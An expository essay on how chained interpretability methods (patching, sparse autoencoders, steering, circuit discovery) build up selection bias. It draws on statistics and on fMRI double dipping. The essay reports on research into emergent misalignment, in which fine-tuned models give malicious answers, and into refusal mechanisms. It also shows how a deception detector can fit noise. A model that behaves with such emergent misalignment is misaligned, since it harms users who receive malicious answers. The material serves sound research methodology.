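# Chained methods and forking paths in interpretability research: how selection builds up and how to correct for it

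## Background: the methods that get chained and the problem of selection

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training process but not the computation it produces, and a finished network is an enormous collection of unlabelled numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term mechanistic interpretability for work that examines those internal computations in relation to the network's behaviour. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, since a system's outputs alone may not reveal why it produced them.

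Researchers usually run several interpretability methods in sequence. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a common order: observe the network's activity, separate it into distinct parts, intervene on those parts, and put the ones that affect the output into a diagram of the mechanism. Researchers therefore often find a result by searching only in places chosen using an earlier result. This raises the question of how much evidence such a result provides about the network.

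### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and gives every possible next piece of text a score. The pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words), the scores are logits, and a fixed formula turns logits into probabilities. Between input and output, the model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it:

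$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the other two terms are the outputs of the layer's attention module and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Because layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the starting vector plus every component's output, so it makes sense to ask how much one component contributed.

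An attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and carry information between positions. A head can, for instance, copy a name from early in a sentence to the position where the model must predict the next word. An MLP works on one position at a time, and its units, called neurons, each compute a single number. The activations of a part of the network are the numbers it produces on a given input. A component is any internal part that a method can single out: a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a connection between two of these.

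GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 144 attention heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) and 36,864 neurons. Modern models are far larger. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, processes a 1,024-token prompt.

### The indirect object task

Many interpretability experiments use a task called indirect object identification. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and built a dataset for it by inserting random names, places and objects into 15 sentence templates. They chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names so far, drop the one that occurs twice, and output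 the one that remains.

Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 examples, which means odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". The right name gets the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the same model an accuracy of only about 80%, probably under a stricter rule for success, since "Mary" can score higher than "John" but lower than some third word. According to the same paper, the task remains popular because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and new results can be compared with earlier findings.

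### What each method takes in and gives out

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from one place in a model, using labels that someone has supplied, such as whether the name at that position has occurred before. The result is a prediction rule and an accuracy, and a linear rule also gives a direction in activation space. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. Both Barez and colleagues and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore recommend probes as a source of hypotheses, which other methods then have to test.

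Activation patching is such a test. The researcher replaces a component's activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain, the procedure starts with two prompts that differ in one detail. For the store sentence, the second ("corrupted") prompt might have Mary give the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the other, overwrites one component with its saved value, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Repeating this for each component yields one score apiece. With the corrupted activations going into the clean run, the score of component $n$ is

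$$I(n) = L\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{corrupt}})\big) - L(x_{\text{clean}})$$

where $L$ is the chosen measure, for example the logit difference. Patching in this direction reveals which components the behaviour needs. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run reveals which ones are enough to restore it, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give quite different answers. In both cases the scores concern only what differs between the two prompts. A component that helps the model predict *some* name, no matter which, would score about zero here, because both sentences call for a name.

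Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, which is practical for 144 heads but not for billions of neurons. Attribution patching quickly estimates the same scores. Nanda introduced it in *Attribution Patching* as a linear approximation that multiplies the change a patch would make to an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as that activation changes.

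$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{corrupt}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

The method uses the same two prompts and the same measure. It estimates a score for every component at once from two forward runs and one backward run, the pass that computes gradients. Nanda estimated the speed-up at roughly 30,000 times for scoring each head at each position in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, on a 100-token prompt. The scores are less accurate where the network is strongly nonlinear between the two activations, because the method relies on a straight-line approximation.

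Neurons make awkward units of study, since a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find better units. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a large stock of activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list. Training minimises

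$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The result is a dictionary of directions, called latents, and, for any new input, a short list of the latents active on it. Dictionaries can be very large. Sharkey and colleagues mention one for GPT-4 with 16 million latents.

A latent has no label at first. To generate one automatically, researchers give a language model the passages on which the latent is most active, along with the activation values, and ask what the passages have in common. The output is a phrase, such as "a name that has already appeared in the sentence". A common way to score a label is to have a person or a second model predict, from the label alone, where the latent will be active.

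In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it generates text, and looks at how the text changes. The direction may come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder, or the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts. The researcher also chooses a layer and a strength. If adding a supposed "refusal" direction makes a model turn down harmless requests, that is evidence that the direction is involved in refusal, though other structures in the network may also affect it.

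Circuit discovery combines these pieces. It takes a task, a set of prompts, an output measure and a description of the network as a graph of components and connections, and it returns a circuit, a subset of those components and connections said to produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues did this by hand for the indirect object task. Working backwards from the output, they found 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. When they replaced the activations of all other heads with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, the 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it matches the full model under a stated test such as this one. Wang and colleagues added two further criteria. A circuit is complete if it still matches the model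 after the same heads are removed from both, and minimal if every head in it makes a difference.

Software now does much of the search for circuits. In the version that Cirillo and colleagues describe, automated circuit discovery checks connections one by one, from output to input, and deletes each one whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, instead use attribution patching to score all connections at once and keep the top scorers as the circuit. Researchers have to choose the threshold or the number of connections to keep, and that choice is a forking path, a defensible decision that could have gone another way.

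### Selection, exploration and confirmation

Suppose a thousand people each flip a fair coin ten times. About eleven of them will get nine or more heads. Someone who sees only these eleven, and does not know about the other 989, will be impressed, because each person had only about a one in a hundred chance of doing so well. But on their next ten flips, the eleven will average five heads, like everyone else. A selection effect is the bias that arises when someone examines a result because it already looked good.

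The eleven are false positives, cases that pass a test without having the property it is meant to detect. A false negative is a case that has the property but fails the test. If one person in the crowd has a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, that person has about an 85% chance of failing when the pass mark is nine heads. Lowering the mark to seven cuts the risk to 35%, but about 170 ordinary flippers then pass as well. Where to put the mark depends on which mistake is worse. In Nanda's terms for interpretability, a false positive is an unimportant component that seems important, and a false negative is an important one that seems not to matter. Nanda considers false negatives much worse for attribution patching, which that write-up uses to suggest candidates for stricter tests.

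The same input and patch always give the same score in a trained network, but chance still affects the score through the choice of inputs. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as an average over a distribution of prompt pairs, so a score from a few pairs is an estimate, and it can be too high or too low because of peculiarities in those prompts. For example, Nanda notes that "John" is a more common token than "Mary", which in GPT-2 small raises its logit by about 1 relative to "Mary", against a total logit difference of about 3. Including each prompt with the names swapped cancels this bias, but a researcher has to notice it first. Training a sparse autoencoder also involves chance, because it starts from random numbers and a different start can lead to a different dictionary.

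Whether a score that is high by chance does harm depends on how people use it. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory from confirmatory work. In exploratory work, the researcher looks for hypotheses, typically by patching components one at a time across the model, with prompts that differ in some narrow respect. In confirmatory work, the researcher tests an existing hypothesis by patching many components together, typically everything outside the proposed circuit, over a wide range of prompts, and checking whether the behaviour survives. A false positive in an exploratory sweep does little harm as long as everyone treats the results as hypotheses that still need testing.

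Statisticians have a stricter standard for a confirmatory test. The researcher should choose the hypothesis and the test before seeing the data (preregistration puts this on record), and the data should not have suggested the hypothesis. An experiment can meet Heimersheim and Nanda's description without meeting this standard. For example, a researcher may patch everything outside a circuit at once and find that the behaviour survives, but test this on the same sentences used to pick out the circuit. Those sentences can't independently confirm the circuit because they were used to select it.

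## How one method's output becomes the next method's search space

Picking out a circuit and then testing it on the same sentences is a two-stage chain. Many studies use longer chains, and notation helps track what each stage removes and which data it uses.

### Candidate sets, scores and cut-offs

Let $C_0$ be the full set of candidates, for example all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. The first stage scores every candidate and keeps those that pass a cut-off. The survivors form $C_1$, the second stage scores only those, and so on:

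$$C_0 \supseteq C_1 \supseteq C_2 \supseteq \dots \qquad C_j = \{\, c \in C_{j-1} : s_j(c;\, D_j) \ge t_j \,\}$$

Here $s_j$ is the scoring rule at stage $j$, $t_j$ is the cut-off, and $D_j$ is the data the stage uses, usually a set of prompts. A filter is a stage meant to shrink the candidate set. Researchers compute $s_2$ only for candidates in $C_1$, so the study has no evidence on how the rejected candidates would have done in the second test. When $D_2$ is the same as $D_1$, any peculiarities of that data affect both stages.

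If two stages use fixed thresholds, their order affects only the amount of computation, because a candidate has to pass both tests either way. But many filters keep the top $k$ candidates, and then the order can change the result. For example, the ten best heads by an exact test may not all be among the hundred best by a quick estimate. A top-$k$ filter also returns $k$ candidates every time, even from a network that contains nothing worth finding.

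### How many pipelines there could have been

Each scoring rule, cut-off and data set is a choice. Coqueret (2024), in *Forking paths in financial economics*, treats an empirical study as a sequence of $J$ operations, with $r_j$ options at the $j$-th. The number of complete paths through the study is the product

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{J} r_j$$

One of Coqueret's illustrations has four operations with 2, 3, 2 and 3 options. An interpretability pipeline of that size might have two output measures (logit difference or the probability of the right answer), three ways to estimate each component's effect, two cut-offs (the top 100 or the top 1,000), and three kinds of replacement activation in the final test (zeros, an average, or values from another prompt). That gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 specifications, or complete sets of choices for the pipeline. Adding a fifth choice with three options raises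 the number to 108.

Having many specifications does no harm if all 36 pick out the same heads, but researchers have to run them to find out. When Coqueret did this for forecasts of stock-market returns, each extra choice left open widened the average range of the test statistic by at least 30%. In a chained pipeline, an early choice also affects which candidates the later stages score.

### Why researchers chain at all

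Researchers chain methods mainly to save compute time. At one run per second, patching each of the 2.7 billion neuron activations in the Chinchilla example would take about 85 years for a single pair of prompts. If they first use attribution patching to select the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, patching those exactly takes about 17 minutes at the same speed.

Steering also takes a lot of work, because the model must write answers for each candidate and a grader must mark them. Testing a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on 44 questions would take more than 92 million answers, even with only one answer per question for each latent.

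Kramár and colleagues point out that exhaustive patching of large components, such as whole layers, is practical on short prompts and that their faster methods bring no benefit there. A researcher who filters first in such a case loses information and saves very little computation.

### Attribution patching, then activation patching

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the usual practice as searching broadly with approximations that take little compute, then testing a short list with direct interventions. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the researcher first estimates every component's effect with attribution patching and ranks the components by the size of the estimate. In the second stage, which Kramár and colleagues call verification, the researcher works down the list, patches each component exactly, and drops those whose true effect is small.

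The researcher patches only the components with the highest estimates. This verification removes false positives from that group, but it misses important components whose estimates were low, which can happen for several known reasons. Finding all of them would require patching every component.

Both stages use the same prompt pairs, so verification corrects the straight-line estimate's error on those prompts but can't correct for the prompts being unrepresentative. In one test, Kramár and colleagues built 120 prompt pairs from just six names. If a head handles those six names unusually well, both its estimate and its exact score will overstate its effect on names in general.

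Some newer methods still account for components outside the short list. Zhang and Wang propose a chain called Screen–Flag–Fix. It computes an attribution estimate for every component, then a reliability score that compares the estimate with the largest term the straight-line approximation leaves out. It corrects the suspect estimates and keeps the rest unchanged. Every component stays in the candidate set because the filter only selects which scores to correct.

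Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compare two ways to use a fixed number of exact measurements. The baseline measures only the components with the largest estimates. Their method uses some of the measurements on a sample drawn from the full range of estimates, then shifts every unmeasured estimate by the median error in that sample. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error across components by 17% to 26% at the same running time. Measuring a few components that the usual chain would skip can therefore help, at least when a researcher wants accurate scores for every component.

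A chain can also go from coarse to fine. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of how models refuse harmful requests, first used activation patching to find the five layers with the largest effect on refusal. It then applied attribution patching only to the components inside those layers. Part of the stated reason is that early layers probably register that a request is harmful, while the study aimed to find where the model carries out the refusal. That view is reasonable, but the filter makes the result depend on it, since even an important head in the sixth-ranked layer would never get a score.

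### The persona latents

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses a longer chain. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, may give malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find the cause, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o and narrowed down the autoencoder's latents in stages.

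| Stage | Candidates | Score | Data | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | 2.1 million | Rise in average activation after fine-tuning | 44 evaluation questions | 1,000 |
| Steer | 1,000 | Misaligned answers at a fixed steering strength of 0.4 | The same 44 questions | 40 |
| Tune | 40 | Misaligned answers at the highest strength that keeps incoherent answers to 10% or less | The same 44 questions | 10 |
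| Interpret | 10 | None; the team describes what each latent responds to | Web text and chat logs | 10 |

The comparison removes more than 99.9% of the latents. It averages the rise in activity over nine misaligned models, so one odd fine-tuning run can't get a latent through unless the rise in that run is very large. But because it ranks latents by how much their activity rose, latents that became less active never reach the steering stage, though they could matter. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after similar fine-tuning and found that the fine-tuning also suppresses latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

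OpenAI's latents are numbered by their rank in the comparison, so we can check how well the first filter predicted the later scores. The latent that steered most strongly toward misalignment, which the team named "toxic persona", is number 10. The other nine finalists are numbers 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. Four of the ten rank in the top 100, compared with one expected by chance, so the rise in activation is a useful guide, but a rough one, since the nine latents with the largest rise all dropped out. No finalist ranks below 573, which suggests that few strong latents lie beyond the cut-off at 1,000, but this is a guess because nobody steered with those latents.

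The tuning stage tries 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75, for each of the 40 latents, using the same 44 questions as the previous two stages. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues note that their procedure has an unfair advantage because it begins with an evaluation that already brings out the bad behaviour. They checked how much the first stage depends on this by ranking the latents again, using 100 examples from each of the nine fine-tuning data sets. The four strongest latents ranked between 45th and 73rd. Two of the other six fell outside the top 1,000, so the team would never have steered with them under this ranking. Changing the data at this stage therefore changes the exact membership of the final ten but not the main finding. The check did not cover the later stages, where the steering scores still come from the original questions.

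To interpret the latents, the team searched other data, web text and real chat logs, for the passages that activate each one most. For "toxic persona" these were mostly quotes from morally questionable characters and, in the chats, offensive material and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. These passages are new evidence about what the latent responds to, but the team collected them only for the ten finalists, so they can't show how many of the other 2.1 million latents would have received a similar description.

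Vetter and colleagues add a further stage. They search a million web documents for text linked to the latents that control misalignment when used for steering, and find recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The documents they find depend on which latents reached this stage, and therefore on every earlier cut-off.

### Chains as software

Researchers used to connect such stages with their own scripts. Toolkits released in 2026 package them. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, describe a framework in which each step stores its result under a name and later steps look it up. One step can store a list of selected components, and a patching or ablation step then takes that list as its targets. (Ablation means replacing a component's output with zeros, an average, or values from elsewhere.)

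In one small example, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran six sentences containing the word "California" through a sparse autoencoder and kept the eight latents most active on that word. They went down this list to the first latent whose three most promoted output tokens were all variants of "California", and steered with it on four unrelated prompts. At the highest strength, all four outputs collapsed into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". They note that the selection doesn't show that the latent responds only to California. If none of the eight latents promotes a matching token, their code steers with the top-ranked one anyway.

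A later stage can also contradict an earlier one. In a reproduction of the indirect object study, Bayat Makou and colleagues patched each head of GPT-2 small separately. The three heads that most reduced the logit difference were the three "name movers" reported in the original study, which copy the correct name to the output. But when they replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference rose only from 3.484 to 3.520. Other heads may have taken over, since the original study also found backup name movers. The two tests support different conclusions about whether the model needs these heads, and a chain that stopped after patching individual heads would have missed the conflict.

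*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, which covers the sequence from finding a circuit to using it. The toolkit has 13 discovery algorithms, six kinds of diagnostic test and seven kinds of application. The file passed between stages contains a score for each component and the settings that produced those scores.

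The filtering starts with the prompts. An optional check grades a data set before discovery, partly on whether the model already answers correctly often enough. In a study of refusals, the software also dropped 69 of 334 prompt pairs because the two versions did not line up token for token. Discovery then scores the components and, at the setting Seth and colleagues use throughout, removes the lowest 30%. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, that leaves 371 of 528 components, a far looser filter than the one in the persona study. Evaluation scores the circuit on several measures but removes nothing, and the researcher decides whether to go on. The last stage uses the component scores to change the model, for example by pruning (deleting) low-scoring parts or fine-tuning only high-scoring ones.

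The standard set-up uses 256 examples for discovery and 256 for evaluation. Seth and colleagues state that the two sets don't overlap in the intervention studies, but they don't state this for the other studies.

Pruning results from Seth and colleagues show how much can depend on the first stage. They deleted 30% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on yes-or-no reading questions. The model kept 98.6% of its accuracy when pruned using scores from the discovery algorithm IBCircuit, 57.1% using scores from another algorithm, EAP-IG, and 51.9% with random deletion. The evaluation stage would have been a poor guide to choosing between algorithms. Across ten scoring methods, those with higher faithfulness under patching tended to leave less accuracy after pruning, with a rank correlation of −0.78. These results come from a single run on one model and one task, and Seth and colleagues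 report that the sign of the correlation changes between tasks.

Fine-tuning only the top-scoring 30% of components worked well, but so did fine-tuning a random 30%. The average difference in accuracy was −0.001 across 16 combinations of scoring method and model. Without the random comparison, readers could easily have mistaken the success of this last stage for evidence that the discovery stage had found the right components.

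In both toolkits, researchers can sometimes swap one method for another by changing one line of code. This makes it equally easy to compare specifications and report all of them or to keep trying until one works.

### Place first or algorithm first

In all the chains so far, researchers locate a part of the network before working out what it does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls this order "where-then-what" and contrasts it with "what-then-where", which starts from a proposed algorithm. Both are ways to search for a pair consisting of an algorithm and a mapping that specifies which parts of the network carry it out.

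In where-then-what, the researcher first looks for a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour. The usual criterion is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagree:

$$\text{error}(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[S(x) = g(x)]$$

where $S(x)$ is the circuit's output on input $x$, $g(x)$ is the model's, and $X$ is the set of inputs. Interpretation comes afterwards and covers only the parts in the circuit. This order rules out places first. If a component fails the cut-off, no explanation that gives it a role can come up later, however well that explanation would have fitted.

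In what-then-where, the researcher writes down an algorithm and searches the activations for its intermediate variables. For the indirect object task, the algorithm might be "find the repeated name and output the other one", with the repeated name as its variable. To test a possible location for the variable, the researcher performs an interchange. They take the sentence in which John gives the drink and set the variable to its value in another sentence, where Mary is the repeated name, so the algorithm now outputs "John". They then make the matching swap in the network at the variable's supposed location and check whether the network's answer changes in the same way. Interchange accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Because there are so many possible locations, one common method uses gradient descent to search for the best match, and it can spread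 a variable over many neurons.

This order rules out algorithms first. "Find the latest name and output the other one" gives the same answers on sentences like these, but a researcher who doesn't think of it won't test it. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose candidate algorithms, and that earlier work proposed a few by hand. High interchange accuracy therefore supports an algorithm only over the alternatives someone has proposed. Neither order guarantees a single explanation, since Méloux and colleagues found several that passed in full on networks small enough to check every possibility.

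Researchers often mix the two orders. The study that found the 26 heads for the indirect object task located the heads first and then worked out their functions, but the researchers had a candidate algorithm in mind before they patched the first head. That algorithm had already narrowed their search, so choosing it is also a step in the chain, although it has no scoring rule or cut-off that anyone could write down.

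## How selection inflates the scores of what survives

Because scores are partly luck, the candidates that survive a cut-off have scores that are too high on average. The size of the error depends on how many candidates there were and how noisy their scores were.

### The winner's curse

Write the observed score of candidate $k$ as

$$Y_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $\mu_k$ is its true effect, the average over all the prompts the researcher cares about, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise from the particular prompts in the study. For any candidate picked in advance, the noise averages zero. Now let $w$ be the candidate with the largest observed score and $b$ the one with the largest true effect. Since $w$ scores at least as high as $b$ in every data set,

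$$E[Y_w] \ge E[Y_b] = \mu_b \ge E[\mu_w]$$

The left side is the winner's average score, and the right side is its average true effect. The difference is the winner's average noise, which is therefore zero or more. Each score is the sum of a true effect and noise, so picking the highest score favours both large effects and large positive noise.

If the true effects and the noise both follow bell curves, with variances $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$, we can also say how much of a lead to expect on new prompts:

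$$E[\mu_k \mid Y_k] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(Y_k - m)$$

Here $m$ is the average true effect. If the two variances are equal, half of any candidate's lead over the average is noise, and if the candidates' true effects don't differ, all of it is noise.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it also makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable. A 90% confidence interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, computed the standard interval for the top scorer in 2,000 simulated data sets. It contained the top scorer's true value 0.85% of the time when no candidate had any effect, 77.9% with medium effects, and 88.8% with strong effects. When effects are strong, the best candidate nearly always wins, so luck has little influence on which one is selected.

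In another of their simulations, one candidate had a real effect, four times the noise's standard deviation, and the others had none. The interval contained the true value 93.6% of the time when the real candidate won, but never when another one did. The same curse affects lists of the top $k$. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) study it in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* for treatments in trials, models on leaderboards and the most predictive features in a model.

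### How good the best of many null scores looks

Suppose that no candidate has any effect, so every score is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that a given score exceeds a height $t$ falls off roughly as $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. With $N$ candidates, about $N$ times that many scores exceed $t$, and the largest one lies near the height at which this number drops to one. Solving for $t$ gives

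$$E\left[\max_k Y_k\right] \approx \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

The approximation runs somewhat high at realistic sizes, as a comparison with more exact values shows.

| Candidates | Average largest null score (in units of $\sigma$) | $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 144 (attention heads in GPT-2 small) | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 36,864 (neurons in GPT-2 small) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 2.1 million (latents in OpenAI's persona study) | 5.0 | 5.4 |

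These values assume that the candidates' scores are independent. If many latents respond to nearly the same thing, there are fewer separate chances of a high score by luck, so the largest score is lower.

The best null score grows slowly with the number of candidates. The persona study started with almost 15,000 times as many candidates as GPT-2 small has heads, yet its best null score is less than twice as high. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so using four times as many prompts halves the amount by which luck inflates the top score. A researcher with 10,000 candidates would have to cut the list to about 23 to get the same reduction.

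### A detector made of noise

A chained method can combine many small chance correlations into one impressive result. For example, a researcher might have a dictionary of 10,000 latents whose activations are independent random numbers, and 100 prompts, 50 labeled "deceptive" and 50 labeled "honest". The researcher scales each latent to have mean zero and variance one over the prompts, then correlates it with the label. They keep the 20 latents with the strongest correlations in either direction, flip the sign of those with negative correlations, and add the 20 together. The resulting detector classifies a prompt as "deceptive" if the sum is above zero.

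With 100 prompts, a null correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Keeping the 20 strongest correlations out of 10,000 latents selects 0.1% at each end of the bell curve, so the cut-off is about 0.31 in absolute value. The average absolute correlation among the 20 is about 0.33.

Each of the 20 therefore averages +0.33 on the deceptive prompts and −0.33 on the honest ones, and their sum averages ±6.6. Within each group, a latent still has a variance of about $1 - 0.33^2 = 0.89$, so the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20 \times 0.89} \approx 4.22$. The detector is right whenever this scatter doesn't carry the sum across zero, and the probability of that is

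$$\Phi\left(\frac{6.6}{4.22}\right) = \Phi(1.56) \approx 0.94$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the standard bell curve up to the given point. The detector gets about 94 of the 100 prompts right. On new prompts the latents still have nothing to do with the label, so it gets 50% right.

The best single latent of the 10,000 would classify only about 66% of the same prompts correctly. The detector would reach 99.9% with 100 latents instead of 20, but only about 68% with 20 latents and 1,000 prompts. All of these versions would get 50% on new prompts.

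### Cross-validating only the last stage

Cross-validation won't reveal that the detector behind the 94% has fitted noise if the researcher keeps the same 20 latents throughout. In cross-validation, the researcher fits the detector on 90 prompts, tests it on the other ten, and repeats until every prompt has been in the test group. This does catch many other cases in which a model has fitted noise.

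After the filter, only the 20 signs are left to fit. A correlation above 0.3 over 100 prompts will almost never change direction when ten of them are dropped, so the signs stay the same and the accuracy stays at 94%. This accuracy is inflated because the researcher already used the ten test prompts to choose the latents. If the researcher instead repeats the filter in every round, using only the 90 training prompts, the accuracy falls to about 50%, which shows that the detector is worthless.

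Cancer researchers made this mistake with gene data by selecting genes outside the cross-validation. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, examined two data sets that others had used to claim near-perfect diagnosis from a handful of genes. One had 62 colon samples with 2,000 genes each, and the other had 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129. With three genes selected outside the cross-validation, one type of classifier had an error of 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. When gene selection was moved inside, the errors rose to about 15% and 5%.

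The real data contained a signal, so correcting for selection worsened the results but did not eliminate them. To isolate the effect of selection, Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the colon labels, which removes any link between genes and disease, and repeated the analysis on 20 shuffled sets. Cross-validation after gene selection gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes and roughly 10% with eight. Repeating the selection in every round of cross-validation gave an average error of 40% to 45%, about what guessing would achieve given that 40 of the 62 samples were tumours.

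Even this study did not repeat every stage of selection in every round. To save computing time in the three-gene analysis, Ambroise and McLachlan first used all the samples to cut each data set to its 400 most promising genes, and said they would ignore the small bias this caused. Researchers are most tempted to skip repeating the first filter because it takes so much computation.

### Freedman's paradox

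Significance tests fail in the same way. The statistician David Freedman showed this in 1983 with a two-pass regression on random numbers. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, repeated the simulation 1,000 times instead of Freedman's ten. Each data set had 100 rows, 50 predictors and an outcome, all independent noise. The first pass fitted the outcome to all 50 predictors. The second kept only those with a p-value below 0.25 and fitted them again to the same rows. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there is no real relationship.)

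On the first pass, the average p-value for the regression as a whole was 0.50, as expected for noise. On the second pass it was 0.011, which most journals would accept as significant.

The arithmetic is easy to follow. The F statistic compares the share of variance that a regression explains, per predictor, with the share left over, per remaining degree of freedom. With 50 noise predictors and 100 rows, the regression explains about half the variance by chance, so $F = (0.50/50)/(0.50/50) = 1$. The filter keeps about a quarter of the predictors, 12 or 13, and these explain 31% of the variance on average. That gives

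$$F \approx \frac{0.31/12.5}{0.69/87.5} \approx 3.1$$

close to the average of 3.28 in the simulation. The second regression explains less than the first but looks far better, because the test takes no account of the 37 or so predictors that the filter removed.

Even a very loose cut-off, like the one here, does not prevent inflated scores. The problem is common when there are about as many variables as data points, according to *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009). An interpretability study with 100 prompts and thousands of latents has far more variables than data points.

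### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued publicly about this problem, and their methods closely resemble interpretability pipelines. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes linked to blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. Researchers usually pick out some voxels and study those in detail. Selecting something and then testing it on the same data, as if it had been chosen in advance, is called circular analysis or double dipping.

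In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They left open whether the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular part and the distortion may be small.

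To show that it can also be large, they tried to decode from brain activity what kind of object people were looking at and which of two judgements people were making about it. They used all the scanning runs to select voxels that differed between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. Accuracy was above 90% for both the object and the judgement, and it was just as high when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

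When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, decoding of the judgement also fell to chance, while decoding of the object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The judgement result was therefore an artefact and the object result was real but exaggerated, a difference the original analysis could not reveal. A probe has the same flaw if a researcher picks its neurons using all the prompts, even if its training and test prompts are separate.

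A strict statistical correction at the selection stage does not protect the next stage either. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located it by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B inside the region they had found. The true difference was zero, but the test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. Some voxels at the edge of the region were included partly because noise raised their activity in A, and the same noise made A look stronger than B.

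Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from published correlations that looked too high. Noise in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate, even if the underlying quantities match perfectly. The limit is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is how well a measurement agrees with itself when repeated. With generous reliabilities of 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI, the limit is about 0.75, but the published correlations often exceeded it.

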